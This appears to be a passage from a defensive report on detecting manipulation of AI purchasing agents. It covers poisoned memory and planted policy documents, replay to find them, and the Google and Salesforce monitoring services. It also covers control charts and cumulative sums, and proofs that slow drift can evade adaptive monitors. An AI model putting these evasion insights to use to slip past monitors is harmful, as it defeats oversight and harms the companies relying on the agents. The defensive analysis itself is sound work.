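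If 0.1% of runs are manipulated, a monitor that catches 93.3% of them can flag no more than about one in 1,070 legitimate runs if at least half its alerts are to be real. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor's false-positive rate is this low, a company would have to test it on about 3,200 legitimate runs and get no false alarms.

Detectors that look for injected text have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that the precision of one such detector falls from 89% when one text in ten contains an injection to 43% when one in 100 does and 7% when one in 1,000 does.

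False alarms also accumulate if a detector checks every tool reply separately. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that such a detector has to work at a very low false-positive rate because it sees far more harmless replies than injected ones. Legitimate purchasing runs in the TraceAegis study averaged nine tool calls. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 8.6% of nine-call runs.

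Precision also depends on how unusual the legitimate work is. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple detector that used the tools called and features such as run length. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. Precision would have been 11.7% if all the legitimate runs had been ordinary, and 3.9% if they had all contained alarming text. The choice of benchmark made an even larger difference for AlignmentCheck, the tool that compares each action with the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision at the same base rate would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift. A company therefore can't assume that a false-positive rate from a published test applies to its own agents.

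An alert with a precision of 14% can still be useful as a starting point. The effect of further evidence is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if manipulated / chance of the evidence if legitimate)

A base rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. A TraceAegis alert is about 15.6 times as likely for a manipulated run as for a legitimate one (0.933 / 0.06), so it raises the odds to about 0.16, which is the 14% probability in the table. If the investigator then found evidence ten times as likely if the run was manipulated, the probability would rise to 61%.

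This multiplication works only if the new evidence does not repeat the old. An unfamiliar sequence of calls and an unfamiliar tool name may both appear because the company installed a new tool, in which case they should count as one piece of evidence.

### Four checks on a suspicious pattern

An investigator can use four checks to compare manipulation with other explanations:

- **Business event:** did something on record, such as a price change or a new contract, happen before the pattern began, and would it have affected these decisions by about this much?
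- **Beneficiary:** who gained compared with their usual share, and did the company pay more or get less?
- **Shared source:** did the affected decisions use the same document, memory entry or tool reply, and could an outsider have written it?
- **Replay:** if the agent repeats the decision without that source, does it choose differently?

Replay requires the most preparation. The company has to restore the agent's instructions, memory and model version from the time of the decision, and supply the tool replies from the log. It also has to disconnect the ordering tool, or the replay will place another order.

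The next table shows typical results for the planted note and for four legitimate changes.

| Cause | Business event | Beneficiary | Shared source | Replay without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note | None | Northline | The note, from an outsider | Choice changes |
| Supplier price cut | New prices | Northline and the company | Northline's price list | Choice changes |
| Seasonal surge | Same rise last year | Most suppliers | None | Nothing to remove |
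| New policy | Approval by a manager | Suppliers that meet the policy | The policy, from inside the company | Choice changes |
| Model update | Release of the new model | Varies by task | None | Nothing to remove |

Only the business-event column distinguishes the planted note from all four legitimate changes. That check can also mislead, because an unrelated event may happen just before a planted note takes effect, and a legitimate change may go unrecorded.

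#### A supplier cuts its prices

Suppose Northline lowers its toner prices by 8% and starts winning more orders. Northline gains, an outsider wrote the price list, and the agent chooses another supplier if the price list is missing. The price cut looks the same as a planted note on these three points.

Replay shows what caused a decision, but that cause may be a legitimate reason. The investigator can learn more by editing the source than by removing it. If the agent still chooses Northline when it sees the new price without the surrounding sales text, the price is enough to explain the order. If it switches to another supplier, something in the sales text affected its original choice.

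A real price cut can also hide manipulation. If Northline cut the price of toner but its share of paper orders rose too, the investigator still has to explain the rise in paper orders.

Timing alone is weak evidence in a busy company. A company with 50 price changes, contract renewals and software releases in a 13-week quarter averages almost four a week, so nearly any sudden change in an agent's choices would closely follow one of them, even if the two were unrelated.

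#### A seasonal surge

In a busy quarter, the company might make 900 comparable awards instead of 600. Northline would then win about 90 at its usual 10% share, the same number that looked suspicious in the quarter with 600 awards. A monitor that counts wins would raise an alert, while one that measures shares would not.

Shares can also change with the seasons. If Northline sells portable heaters, it will win a larger share of the company's orders every winter, so the best comparison is with the previous winter. A Salesforce post about analysing its logs says that anomaly detection works best when behaviour is consistent and predictable, taking seasonality into account. An agent that started work in March has no earlier winter to compare with, although records of human buyers' orders may help.

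A surge has no shared source to remove, so replay does not apply. But an investigator who finds no shared source cannot rule out manipulation, because the company may not have logged the source. An attacker could also choose to act during a busy period. A few fraudulent refunds are harder to notice in January, when many customers return gifts, than in a quiet month.

#### A new policy

A legitimate policy can produce decisions that look almost exactly like those caused by a planted note. For example, the company might adopt a policy that favours suppliers able to deliver within 48 hours. If Northline is one of only two that can, it will win many more orders, and the agent will cite the policy each time. Replaying the decisions without the policy will change the agent's choice.

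Manipulation differs from legitimate business mainly in who wrote and approved the policy. The investigator should confirm both with the manager concerned, or in a system that neither the agent nor outsiders can write to. A line in the document stating that the finance director approved it is not evidence of approval, because an attacker could have written that line.

A genuine approval does not rule out manipulation. An employee paid by Northline could have drafted the 48-hour rule to favor Northline, and a manager could have approved it in good faith. Here the beneficiary check is more useful than the approval record. The investigator can ask whether the company needed faster delivery and how much it paid for it.

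The beneficiary check can implicate an innocent company or miss an attack. Every award benefits its winner, and the winner may know nothing about the manipulation. A marketing agency, for example, could have planted the text without telling Northline. An attacker who wants to harm one supplier may leave no obvious winner, because the lost orders will go to several competitors.

#### A model update

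When a provider updates a model, many agents can change their behaviour on the same day. A purchasing agent may start choosing different suppliers while a refund agent starts asking for more photographs. A note about toner planted to manipulate the purchasing agent would not affect refunds, so simultaneous changes across unrelated tasks suggest that the update is the cause.

The investigator can test whether a model update explains the change by giving the old and new models the same past decisions. If the new model makes the new choices from the old inputs, the update explains the change. But an update can also make an agent more susceptible to a note already in its memory. The table below shows Northline's share of awards in an invented example.

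| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 12% |
| New model | 11% | 85% |

The change required both the model update and the note. This is plausible because models differ widely in their resistance to planted text, as the memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues showed. An investigator who looked only at dates would blame the update, and one who replayed the decisions only on the old model would conclude that the note had no effect.

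The comparison is possible only while the old model is available. A company can run both models on a sample of past decisions before it switches and keep the results.

### A planted policy that looks like a faulty model

The hardest cases combine a fake policy with a plausible alternative explanation. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied such an attack on a simulated team of three agents that share a document store. One agent retrieves company policies, another summarises the obligations, and a third writes a report for executives. The attacker needs only permission to upload a document. The planted document reads like a compliance policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules require them to leave out.

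The researchers tested 70 planted documents on five open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Four safety classifiers checked the documents when the attacker uploaded them and when agents retrieved them, then checked the final reports. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged nothing in about 500 checks each, although AprielGuard was trained on memory poisoning.

In the paper's detailed results, LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents at upload. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that all four classifiers found nothing. Of the 70 planted documents, 54 got past all four classifiers at every stage.

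Ahad and colleagues then applied three existing methods for explaining agent failures to 64 that the planted documents had caused. The correct explanation was memory in every case.

| Method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Searching the log by halves | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Reading the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The summary's claim that the attribution system attributed all 64 failures to the model is also overstated. Only one of the three methods did so, though all three performed poorly. They were built to find which agent caused a failure and when, so distinguishing a faulty model from a poisoned memory was outside their intended use.

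A wrong diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. A company that blames the model may retrain or replace it and leave the planted document in place to affect the next report. Ahad and colleagues describe this cycle but did not test it by retraining a model. They also write that field data shows 31 organisations caught in it, but those are the companies that Microsoft found trying to plant memories in other people's assistants.

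The paper proves that someone auditing only the model cannot distinguish the two causes, because a misaligned model with clean memory could produce the same outputs as a sound model with poisoned memory. The proof does not apply to an investigator who can read the documents the agents retrieved. In 59 of 65 cases, the reasoning of the main test model, gpt-oss-20b, cited the planted document as its authority. A decision record that included this reasoning would have given the investigator an obvious place to start, but no reason to think the policy was fake.

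### Finding the responsible document by replay

Ahad and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, removes one document at a time and repeats the task:

1. Run the agents three times with the full document store. Continue only if the violation appears in at least two of the three runs.
2. Sort the stored documents by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the most frequently retrieved document and run the agents three more times.
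4. If the violation no longer appears in most of the runs, name that document as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and try the next one.

The store in these experiments began with 90 ordinary documents, so checking all of them could take more than 270 runs. Starting with the most frequently retrieved ones shortens the search because a planted document has to reach the agents to have any effect.

The test included 25 attack scenarios. In one, the violation did not reappear reliably, so there was no consistent violation to trace. Replay found the responsible document in 21 of the other 24, or 87.5%. A competing method that examined the content of documents found none. In the three cases replay missed, gpt-oss-20b kept adding patient identifiers after the planted document was removed, because clinical terms in earlier outputs led it to continue.

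The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. The published result also came from the sixth round of testing, and two of the earlier rounds had one false alarm each. Between rounds, the researchers increased the number of repeated runs for some models and replaced one planted document. The method may therefore do somewhat worse on new cases.

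Replay is also easier here than it would be for purchases, because an identifier either appears in a report or does not, while an agent may choose Northline only some of the time. If the agent chose Northline in half of its runs regardless of the note, removing any harmless document would appear to change the majority choice half the time. The investigator can get a more reliable answer by replaying all 40 awards that involved the note without it. If Northline's share falls from 85% to about 10%, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

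Removing one document at a time fails if two planted notes can each produce the effect alone, because the other note remains. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 documents have more than a million combinations. The investigator can instead remove every document from outside the company at once, which takes fewer tests. If the agent's choice changes, the investigator can restore the documents in groups to find which ones caused the change.

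That approach requires reliable labels of origin. Ahad and colleagues show that a label stored with each document survives from one session to the next, but they also point out that if an agent summarises an outsider's document and saves the summary, the system may label the summary as internal. The investigator would then remove the original but leave a copy of its message in memory.

The researchers also propose a warning sign that does not require replay, which is that a document appears in very different searches. In their test, the planted documents appeared in searches by all three agents, while none of the eight ordinary documents appeared for more than one. But a genuine company-wide policy should also appear in many searches, so broad reach is a reason to check a document's origin rather than evidence that it is malicious.

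### Google's layered review

Replaying every decision would be far too expensive, so deployed systems have to choose which cases deserve attention. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that does this in three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the logs and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A more thorough analysis reasons about each flagged session, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
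3. A detailed analysis examines individual tool calls, including their inputs and earlier values.

The reasoning stage is meant to separate complex business logic from unauthorised actions. The service analyses logs after the agent has acted, so it does not slow the agent down, but it also does not prevent actions. Companies have to request access, turn the service on for each agent, keep their logs in the United States and record the full text of prompts and responses.

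The overview gives no accuracy figures, but an invented example shows why layers can help. Suppose the first layer performs like TraceAegis, with 93.3% recall and a 6% false-positive rate, and the reasoning stage then clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases. Overall recall would fall to 84%, but the false-positive rate would fall to 0.6%. If 1% of sessions were manipulated, precision would rise from 14% to 59%.

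The improvement would be smaller if both layers made the same mistakes. For example, a legitimate but rushed emergency purchase could be statistically unusual and also look suspicious to a language model. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives some reason for caution about the reasoning stage. It tested language models as judges of whether other models had hidden intentions, which is a different task from detecting outside manipulation. GPT-4.1's precision fell sharply when only 5% of cases involved hidden intentions. When the judges were not told what kind of intention to look for, most had low precision and missed many real cases.

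Later layers cannot catch a case that the first layer misses, so an order from an approved supplier at a plausible price may never reach the reasoning stage. Google's categories include tool misuse, abuse of privileges, agents that abandon their role and excessive use of computing resources. A purchasing agent that slightly favours one vendor does not clearly fit any of them.

### Salesforce's three baselines

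Salesforce approaches the problem without reading customers' prompts. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, security data scientists at the company, described its system at a conference in March 2026. The system monitors Agentforce, a platform on which some 55,000 organisations run agents (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*). More than 12,000 different agents are active each day, many with custom logic, so one set of rules would not suit them all.

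The system compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the organisation. It measures how often a session queries the database, how much of the available data it retrieves, and whether it opens sensitive or rarely used fields. It then scores how many standard deviations the session is from normal. If an agent usually reads about 20 records per session, with a standard deviation of 5, a session that reads 60 is eight standard deviations above normal.

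Comparing activity with several baselines can show that some unusual behavior is legitimate. An employee who has just moved to finance may look unusual compared with their own history, even though the agent is doing exactly what it does for everyone else in finance. Rittinghouse and Huang report that baselines for agents give far fewer false alarms than baselines for users alone, because agents behave more predictably than people.

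The team abandoned database query complexity as a measure. They had expected attackers to write complicated queries, but the agents write the queries, so the measure mostly reflected how customers had designed their agents. The early logs were also a problem because they didn't link events to a user and an agent.

The scoring method is kept simple so that a language model can explain each alert accurately to an investigator. Results arrive 12 to 24 hours after the session, and the team expects extra false alarms during an agent's first 14 days. The system was still a pilot at the time of the talk. Salesforce planned to let it shut down sessions automatically, but only after a team of testers had attacked the agents in exercises.

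According to the talk and a separate review of it, about 1.8 million prompts a day lead to fewer than 30 alerts, or fewer than one alert per 60,000 prompts. These alerts are unconfirmed, and someone needs to investigate them. The team was still working out which past alerts had been correct, so the system's precision can't be calculated from these figures.

It does not give the system's recall either. If one prompt in 10,000 were part of a separate attack, there would be 180 attacks a day, and the system would miss at least 150 of them even if all 30 alerts were correct. If there were only five attacks a day, the same 30 alerts could include all of them or none.

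A company can also choose how many alerts it gets. Rittinghouse and Huang recommend adjusting the detection method until it produces a manageable number. This is sensible for a team with limited time, but it can hide a loss of recall. Abbasi and colleagues observed this when they moved detectors to a type of work where every tool was new. They used 200 unlabeled runs to reset the alert thresholds so the detectors would raise about as many alerts as before. One detector then caught only 12 to 27% of attacks, depending on the type of work.

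Checking a sample of sessions without alerts gives only a rough upper limit on what the system misses. If investigators examined 3,000 random prompts and found no manipulation, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of prompts were manipulated. At Salesforce's scale, that would still allow up to 1,800 a day.

Staged attacks measure recall more directly, but only for the kinds of attack the testers include. Salesforce's measures work best for detecting someone who extracts unusual amounts of data or opens unusual fields. A purchasing agent influenced by a planted note might read as many records as usual, so its owner would have to stage that attack too. An exercise limited to data theft would not show whether the monitor can detect 34 of 40 orders going to Northline.

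## Slow manipulation and changing baselines

A purchasing agent that suddenly gives the supplier Northline 34 of 40 orders has clearly departed from its past behaviour. If Northline's share instead rises by about a point a month, whether the monitor flags the change depends on which past period it uses as a baseline. Drift is gradual change in an agent's normal behaviour, whether legitimate or caused by an attacker. A monitor with a fixed baseline will eventually flag legitimate drift, such as a supplier gaining share because it keeps improving its prices, but a baseline that keeps updating can absorb gradual manipulation until it counts as normal.

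### Fixed and adaptive control charts

A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it falls outside set limits. The limits come from a reference window of earlier measurements with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

lower limit = μ − kσ

upper limit = μ + kσ

A larger k gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. A fixed chart always uses the same reference window, while an adaptive chart uses the most recent measurements.

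Suppose Northline's monthly share of comparable awards is 10, 13, 8, 11, 7 and 11% in the first six months. The mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, so with k = 3 the limits are 3.4% and 16.6%. The table continues the series. The adaptive chart recalculates its limits each month from the previous six.

| Month | Northline's share | Fixed upper limit | Adaptive upper limit | Alarm |
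|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12% | 16.6% | 16.6% | None |
| 8 | 13% | 16.6% | 17.3% | None |
| 9 | 12% | 16.6% | 17.3% | None |
| 10 | 15% | 16.6% | 17.3% | None |
| 11 | 14% | 16.6% | 19.6% | None |
| 12 | 17% | 16.6% | 17.2% | Fixed chart |
| 13 | 16% | 16.6% | 19.7% | None |
| 14 | 19% | 16.6% | 20.1% | Fixed chart |

The adaptive chart never raises an alarm, although Northline's share nearly doubles. If the share had jumped to 20% in month 7 and stayed there, both charts would have flagged it immediately. But the jump would have pushed the adaptive limit for month 8 up to 25.6%, so that chart would have raised only one alarm.

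The fixed chart does better here only if the rise is manipulation. If Northline had earned a lasting 20% share through better prices, and the agent made about 200 comparable awards a month, the fixed chart would raise a false alarm in almost nine months out of ten.

### Control charts on simulated agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both types of chart on groups of agents that learn from one another. A group of agents has no obvious single measurement like a supplier's share, so they built one from the agents' answers:

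1. At each point in time, put the same questions to every agent and convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. Measure how much the answers differ between agents, and between earlier and later versions of the same agent.
3. Represent each agent at each time as a point, placed so that the distances between points match those differences.
4. Compare the whole group's points at different times, and place the times along a line so that similar states of the group are close together.

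The chart tracks the group's position on this line.

The main simulation ran five agents on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. Each agent had a database of stored answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, as a share price does. The agents started with different parts of this knowledge and learned the rest by questioning one another. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing, so the agents had to let their answers drift to remain useful.

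With no attacker, the fixed chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, while the measurement stayed mostly within the adaptive chart's limits. The researchers then made one of the five agents give a planted phrase in place of its stored answers. The adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row when the agent switched quickly, but the measurement stayed mostly within the limits when it switched gradually. With the gradual switch, the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled lower than after the quick switch.

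Helm and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with no attacker, 100 times with a fast attack and 100 times with a slow attack that reached the same peak. The slow attack triggered alarms less often than the fast one at all three alarm settings. With the widest limits, the alarm rate during the slow attack was almost the same as with no attacker.

These repeated runs used a simple rule in place of the language model to save money. The rule returned a stored answer or "I don't know", and it passed on the planted phrase about as often as the real model had. The agents' accuracy was nearly the same with either. However, the rule can't detect that an answer is suspicious, as a stronger model might.

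The rule also made much larger simulations practical. In one network of 100,000 agents, 100 compromised agents spread the phrase to 57% of the others, but the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without an attack. With a smaller set of questions, attacks that reached every agent in networks of 1,000 or more did increase the alarm rate, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

None of these agents bought anything or handled company data. The attacker was also a member of the group, so it resembled a compromised agent more than an outside supplier who plants a note.

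### What is proved and what is conjectured

An adaptive chart scores each measurement by how many standard deviations it is from the mean, with both calculated from a window of recent measurements. If the current measurement and everything in the window rise by the same amount, the score doesn't change. So once a lasting shift fills the window, the chart raises alarms only at its ordinary false-alarm rate.

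Helm and colleagues use this property to prove that a sufficiently gradual attack can evade any adaptive chart of this kind. For any window length and threshold, the attack can move the system by a chosen amount, up to a limit, while barely raising the chance of an alarm. The proof requires enough compromised agents. It also assumes that measurements are independent and follow one unchanging distribution when nothing is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation did not meet this assumption.

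They also prove that a large enough legitimate shift makes a fixed chart raise false alarms almost every time. Their theorem states that a fixed chart detects adversarial drift, but the published proof does not address that claim. Small shifts can be hard to detect. If manipulation raised Northline's true share from 10% to 12%, the observed monthly share would exceed the fixed limit of 16.6% in only about one month out of 40.

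Helm and colleagues make the broader conjecture that no monitor of any kind can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow attacker. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a 2026 survey of threats to agents, likewise lists how to tell legitimate adaptation from adversarial drift as an open question.

A proof about individual memory updates suggests that the answer depends on what the monitor can observe. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, considered an assistant that reads a statement contradicting what it remembers about its user. Suppose it decides whether to believe the statement using only two facts, namely how recently something confirmed the old memory and which channel the new statement came through. Let δ measure how different attacks and genuine changes look on those two facts, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Against the attacker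 who imitates genuine changes best:

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0, and a rule that accepts only 20% of planted claims must reject at least 80% of genuine changes. Asking the user avoids this limit because it gives the assistant new information.

A run that has drifted and one that has not can leave the same record, as with the $5,800 toner order. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that a monitor limited to such records therefore cannot fully certify that an agent has not drifted. The monitor can still detect narrower kinds of drift statistically.

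### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, can detect a lasting change that is too small to cross a control chart's limits. It converts each measurement x into standard deviations from the baseline, y = (x − μ) / σ, and updates a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + y − a)

The allowance a absorbs ordinary variation. The total S resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long run of low values cannot offset a later rise. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

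With the baseline from Northline's first six months, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the totals for months 7 to 11 are 0.4, 1.3, 1.7, 3.5 and 4.8. The total passes the threshold in month 11, which triggers the alarm one month earlier than the fixed chart does.

The advantage is larger for a small, lasting rise. Suppose Northline's share rises to 12.2%, one standard deviation above the baseline, and stays there. Each month adds an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total, so reaching 4 takes about eight months. Tables from the statistics software company SAS, which account for chance variation, give an average of 8.4 months. An ordinary control chart with k = 3 would take 44 months on average, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter.

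A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The next table gives SAS's averages for an allowance of 0.5, with one measurement a month.

| Threshold | Delay for a rise of one standard deviation | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 months | 118 months |
| 4 | 8.4 months | 335 months |
| 5 | 10.4 months | 931 months |
| 6 | 12.4 months | 2,553 months |

One false alarm in 335 months is very few for a single supplier, but a company that monitored 200 suppliers this way would get one about every seven weeks.

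These figures assume independent, normally distributed measurements and a known mean and standard deviation, which six months of data cannot establish. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that such assumptions are impractical for the varied text that AI systems read and write. Supplier shares are simpler, but a company would still need to test the threshold on its own records.

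A cumulative sum also needs a baseline, so it faces the same dilemma as a control chart. With a fixed baseline, it would flag Northline's move to 12.2% whether manipulation or better prices caused it. Helm and colleagues point out that a rolling baseline absorbs a lasting shift once the shift fills the window.

### Keeping an old baseline

A company can keep its original baseline alongside the current one so that gradual changes remain visible. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compares the two baselines on a simulated agent that slowly moved from mostly safe tools to riskier ones without breaking a rule. The score based on a rolling history peaked at 0.39, then fell to 0.27 as the riskier behavior became part of that history. The score based on the original baseline kept rising and ended at 0.22. The scores use different formulas, so only their directions are comparable.

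With the original baseline, the score did not cross its alarm threshold until step 256, although the drift began at step 50. Fernandez also ran a test in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, but a program with preset probabilities, rather than a language model, chose the tools. These tests included only unwanted changes, so they do not show how often an old baseline would flag legitimate ones.

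Evidence from real language models suggests that replacing an agent's model could often cause false alarms. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used cumulative sums to detect failures within single runs, such as loops and abandoned goals. A monitor trained on agents running Qwen 2.5 7B wrongly flagged 75% of healthy runs when the same tasks ran on Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and rose to 0.89 after retraining on the new model's runs. A company that replaces its agent's model may therefore need a new baseline for tool use and wording. A baseline for prices or supplier shares might last longer because it depends less on how the model works.

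Keeping more history also makes a baseline harder to move. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies monitors that compare new data with the average of past data. If the average covers a fixed-length window, an attacker who supplies all the new data can move the average at a steady rate. If the monitor keeps all past data, each new item counts for less, and the amount of data the attacker needs grows exponentially with how far they want to move the average.

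Their most encouraging result concerns an attacker who supplies only a share ν of the new data. The expected shift then never exceeds ν / (1 − ν) times the distance that triggers an alarm, however long the attack continues. At 5%, that is about a twentieth of the alarm distance. The proof assumes that legitimate data stay centred on the original baseline, so it does not refute Helm and colleagues' conjecture. It still gives companies a reason to limit how much any one outside source can contribute to a baseline. A planted note that the agent reads before every order would get around such a limit.

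### Anchoring to outside facts

An independent reference, such as the market price of toner, is harder for an attacker to corrupt than the agent's own history. A company could track the percentage gap between that price and what its agent pays. If both rise by 10%, the gap stays the same. If the agent increasingly buys from Northline at a premium, the gap widens, even if the change is slow. But this method would miss manipulation that doesn't raise the price, such as shifting orders from equally good rivals to a supplier that charges the market rate. The approach appears untested on purchasing agents.

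Verified outcomes, such as confirmed fraud or failed deliveries, can also serve as a reference. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tested monitoring for systems that make risk decisions, such as fraud detectors. When the relationship between the inputs and fraud changed but the inputs looked the same, the monitor missed the change in all five periods tested.

A fixed set of test cases can help locate the source of a change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies companies that use one language model to score the output of another. A falling score may mean that the product got worse or that the scoring model changed. To tell which, Li had the scoring model repeatedly grade a set of examples that people had already graded. The product cannot affect those examples, so a change in their scores must come from the scoring model. The method detected an unannounced change of model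 version in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product.

A company could adapt this by having its purchasing agent regularly repeat old decisions using the original offers but its current model and memory. If Northline's share rose in live purchases but not in the repeated ones, the cause would probably be something in the new offers. A planted memory could affect both sets of purchases. The test would miss a misleading claim that Northline had just added to its product page. A legitimate new policy could also change the repeated decisions. Li's experiments did not involve business agents.

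The best evidence from real agents concerns a simpler check, in which Dubey used the data returned by the agents' tools to recalculate the totals the agents reported. This caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. The check needs no baseline, but it relies on the tools' data being correct. If a tool returned a plausible but false price, the total would still add up.

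### Approving updates to the baseline

A company can also require someone to approve each baseline update and record the business reason. In the example, that person could approve a new baseline for Northline after confirming its price cut, and the monitor would then measure drift from the new baseline.

A reviewer who sees only the latest change can approve a large shift made in small steps. In the table, Northline's share never rises by more than three points in a month, but by month 14 it is nine points above the original average. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026), which concerns updates to AI models, recommends measuring change from both the previous version and a stable reference, and hiding the test examples from the system that proposes updates. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from users' corrections to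 its alerts but tests each proposed set of reference examples against the original set.

*CAPTURE*, the assistant from the study of memory updates, provides the closest test of approval with language-model agents. When it is unsure about a new claim, it can ask the user, at most once every 12 interactions. It can also quarantine the claim so that it doesn't affect responses. A quarantined claim expires after about two weeks unless it is corroborated.

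In 480 test episodes, attacks on *CAPTURE* succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a filter that judged claims only by their source. *CAPTURE* also adopted more genuine changes, 83.5% against 74.1%. An attacker who adapted to the system raised the success rate to 24.7%, and the filter was then slightly more secure than *CAPTURE*. In about half of the successful attacks in the main test, the user had unknowingly pasted an attacker's text into the conversation. A manager who approves a baseline update could be misled in the same way. However, the tests involved personal preferences, and the approvals were for memories, not a monitor's baseline.

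A company could also focus its reviews on the memories most likely to cause harm. *DriftGuard* (2026) trains a model to estimate, before the agent acts, whether each retrieved memory would divert it from its task. This method needs no baseline of normal behaviour and no replay at the time of the decision.

### Running fast and slow monitors together

Manufacturers often run a control chart and a cumulative sum at the same time. For a shift of three standard deviations, a control chart with k = 3 takes an average of 2.0 measurements to raise an alarm, and a cumulative sum with a threshold of 5 takes 2.6. For a shift of one standard deviation, the control chart takes an average of 44 measurements and the cumulative sum takes 10.

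A company could use an adaptive chart to catch sudden changes and a cumulative sum with an approved, fixed baseline to catch slow ones. In the Northline example, only the cumulative sum would raise an alarm, so the investigator would know to look for a gradual cause.

Helm and colleagues suggest that running a control chart and a cumulative sum together may leave fewer ways to evade both, but they did not test this. Dubey's experiments offer some support for the combination, though only within single runs. A monitor that accumulated evidence caught more failures than one that judged each step separately. The difference was 9 percentage points when three or fewer steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points when at least nine remained. In two datasets of short runs, the monitor that judged each step separately better distinguished failed runs from healthy ones.

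Extra monitors add false alarms, just as testing extra suppliers does. Li found that the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test on a rolling window whenever new data arrived raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. A company should therefore set one false-alarm limit for all its monitors over the whole monitoring period. Based on SAS's figures, halving a slow monitor's false-alarm rate to stay within that limit when adding a fast one would delay the slow monitor's detection of a one-standard-deviation rise by about 1.4 months.

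## How long manipulation can go unnoticed

A monitor's average detection delay covers only part of the time that manipulation lasts. A planted note can sit in an agent's memory for weeks before it affects a decision, and it can keep affecting decisions after an alert while staff look for the cause.

### Four intervals

The next table divides an invented case into four intervals. On 2 March, an outsider plants a note that favours Northline, and the company eventually finds and removes it.

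| Interval | How it ends | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Planting to first effect | On 20 March, the agent chooses Northline because of the note | 18 days |
| First effect to alert | On 8 May, the monitor flags Northline's share of awards | 49 days |
| Alert to confirmation | On 15 May, an investigator establishes that an outsider wrote the note and that it changed the agent's choices | 7 days |
| Confirmation to repair | On 29 May, the company finishes removing the note and its copies and reviewing the affected orders | 14 days |

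Time to detection is measured from the first manipulated decision to its discovery. Here it is 49 days if the alert counts as discovery and 56 days if discovery requires confirmation. The whole episode lasts 88 days.

The company loses nothing between the planting of the note and its first effect, and a monitor that looks only at decisions cannot shorten this interval because no decision has changed yet. The interval still matters because the company may delete evidence before anyone looks for it. The investigator confirms the cause 74 days after the planting, so if the company deletes traces after 60 days, it may never learn where the note came from. The length of the interval depends largely on how often the relevant task comes up. A note about toner might take effect within days, while one about an annual insurance renewal could take most of a year.

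No published study appears to compare how long manipulated agents go undetected with and without monitoring across decisions. Researchers usually report the share of attacks a monitor catches, or measure the delay before detection in steps. In Fernandez's simulation of an agent drifting towards riskier tools, for example, the alarm came 206 steps after the drift began. That many steps might take a busy agent an hour and a rarely used one months.

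A direct comparison would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant the same harmless test notes in many similar agents, monitor a randomly chosen half of them, and record when each note was discovered. Until someone does this, the closest evidence on how long manipulation goes unnoticed comes from employee fraud and network intrusions.

### Fraud by employees

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In each case, someone misused their job to enrich themselves at their employer's expense.

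The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. This is the time from the fraud's first effect to the alert, and it may include some of the time investigators needed to confirm the fraud. The median loss was $40,000 for the third of frauds detected within six months and $1,115,000 for the 5% that lasted more than five years.

Corruption is the closest human counterpart to a supplier steering an AI purchasing agent, because it includes invoice kickbacks and bid rigging. Corruption schemes lasted a median of 12 months and typically cost the employer $12,500 a month. Billing schemes, in which an employee might invent a supplier and approve its invoices, lasted a median of 14 months.

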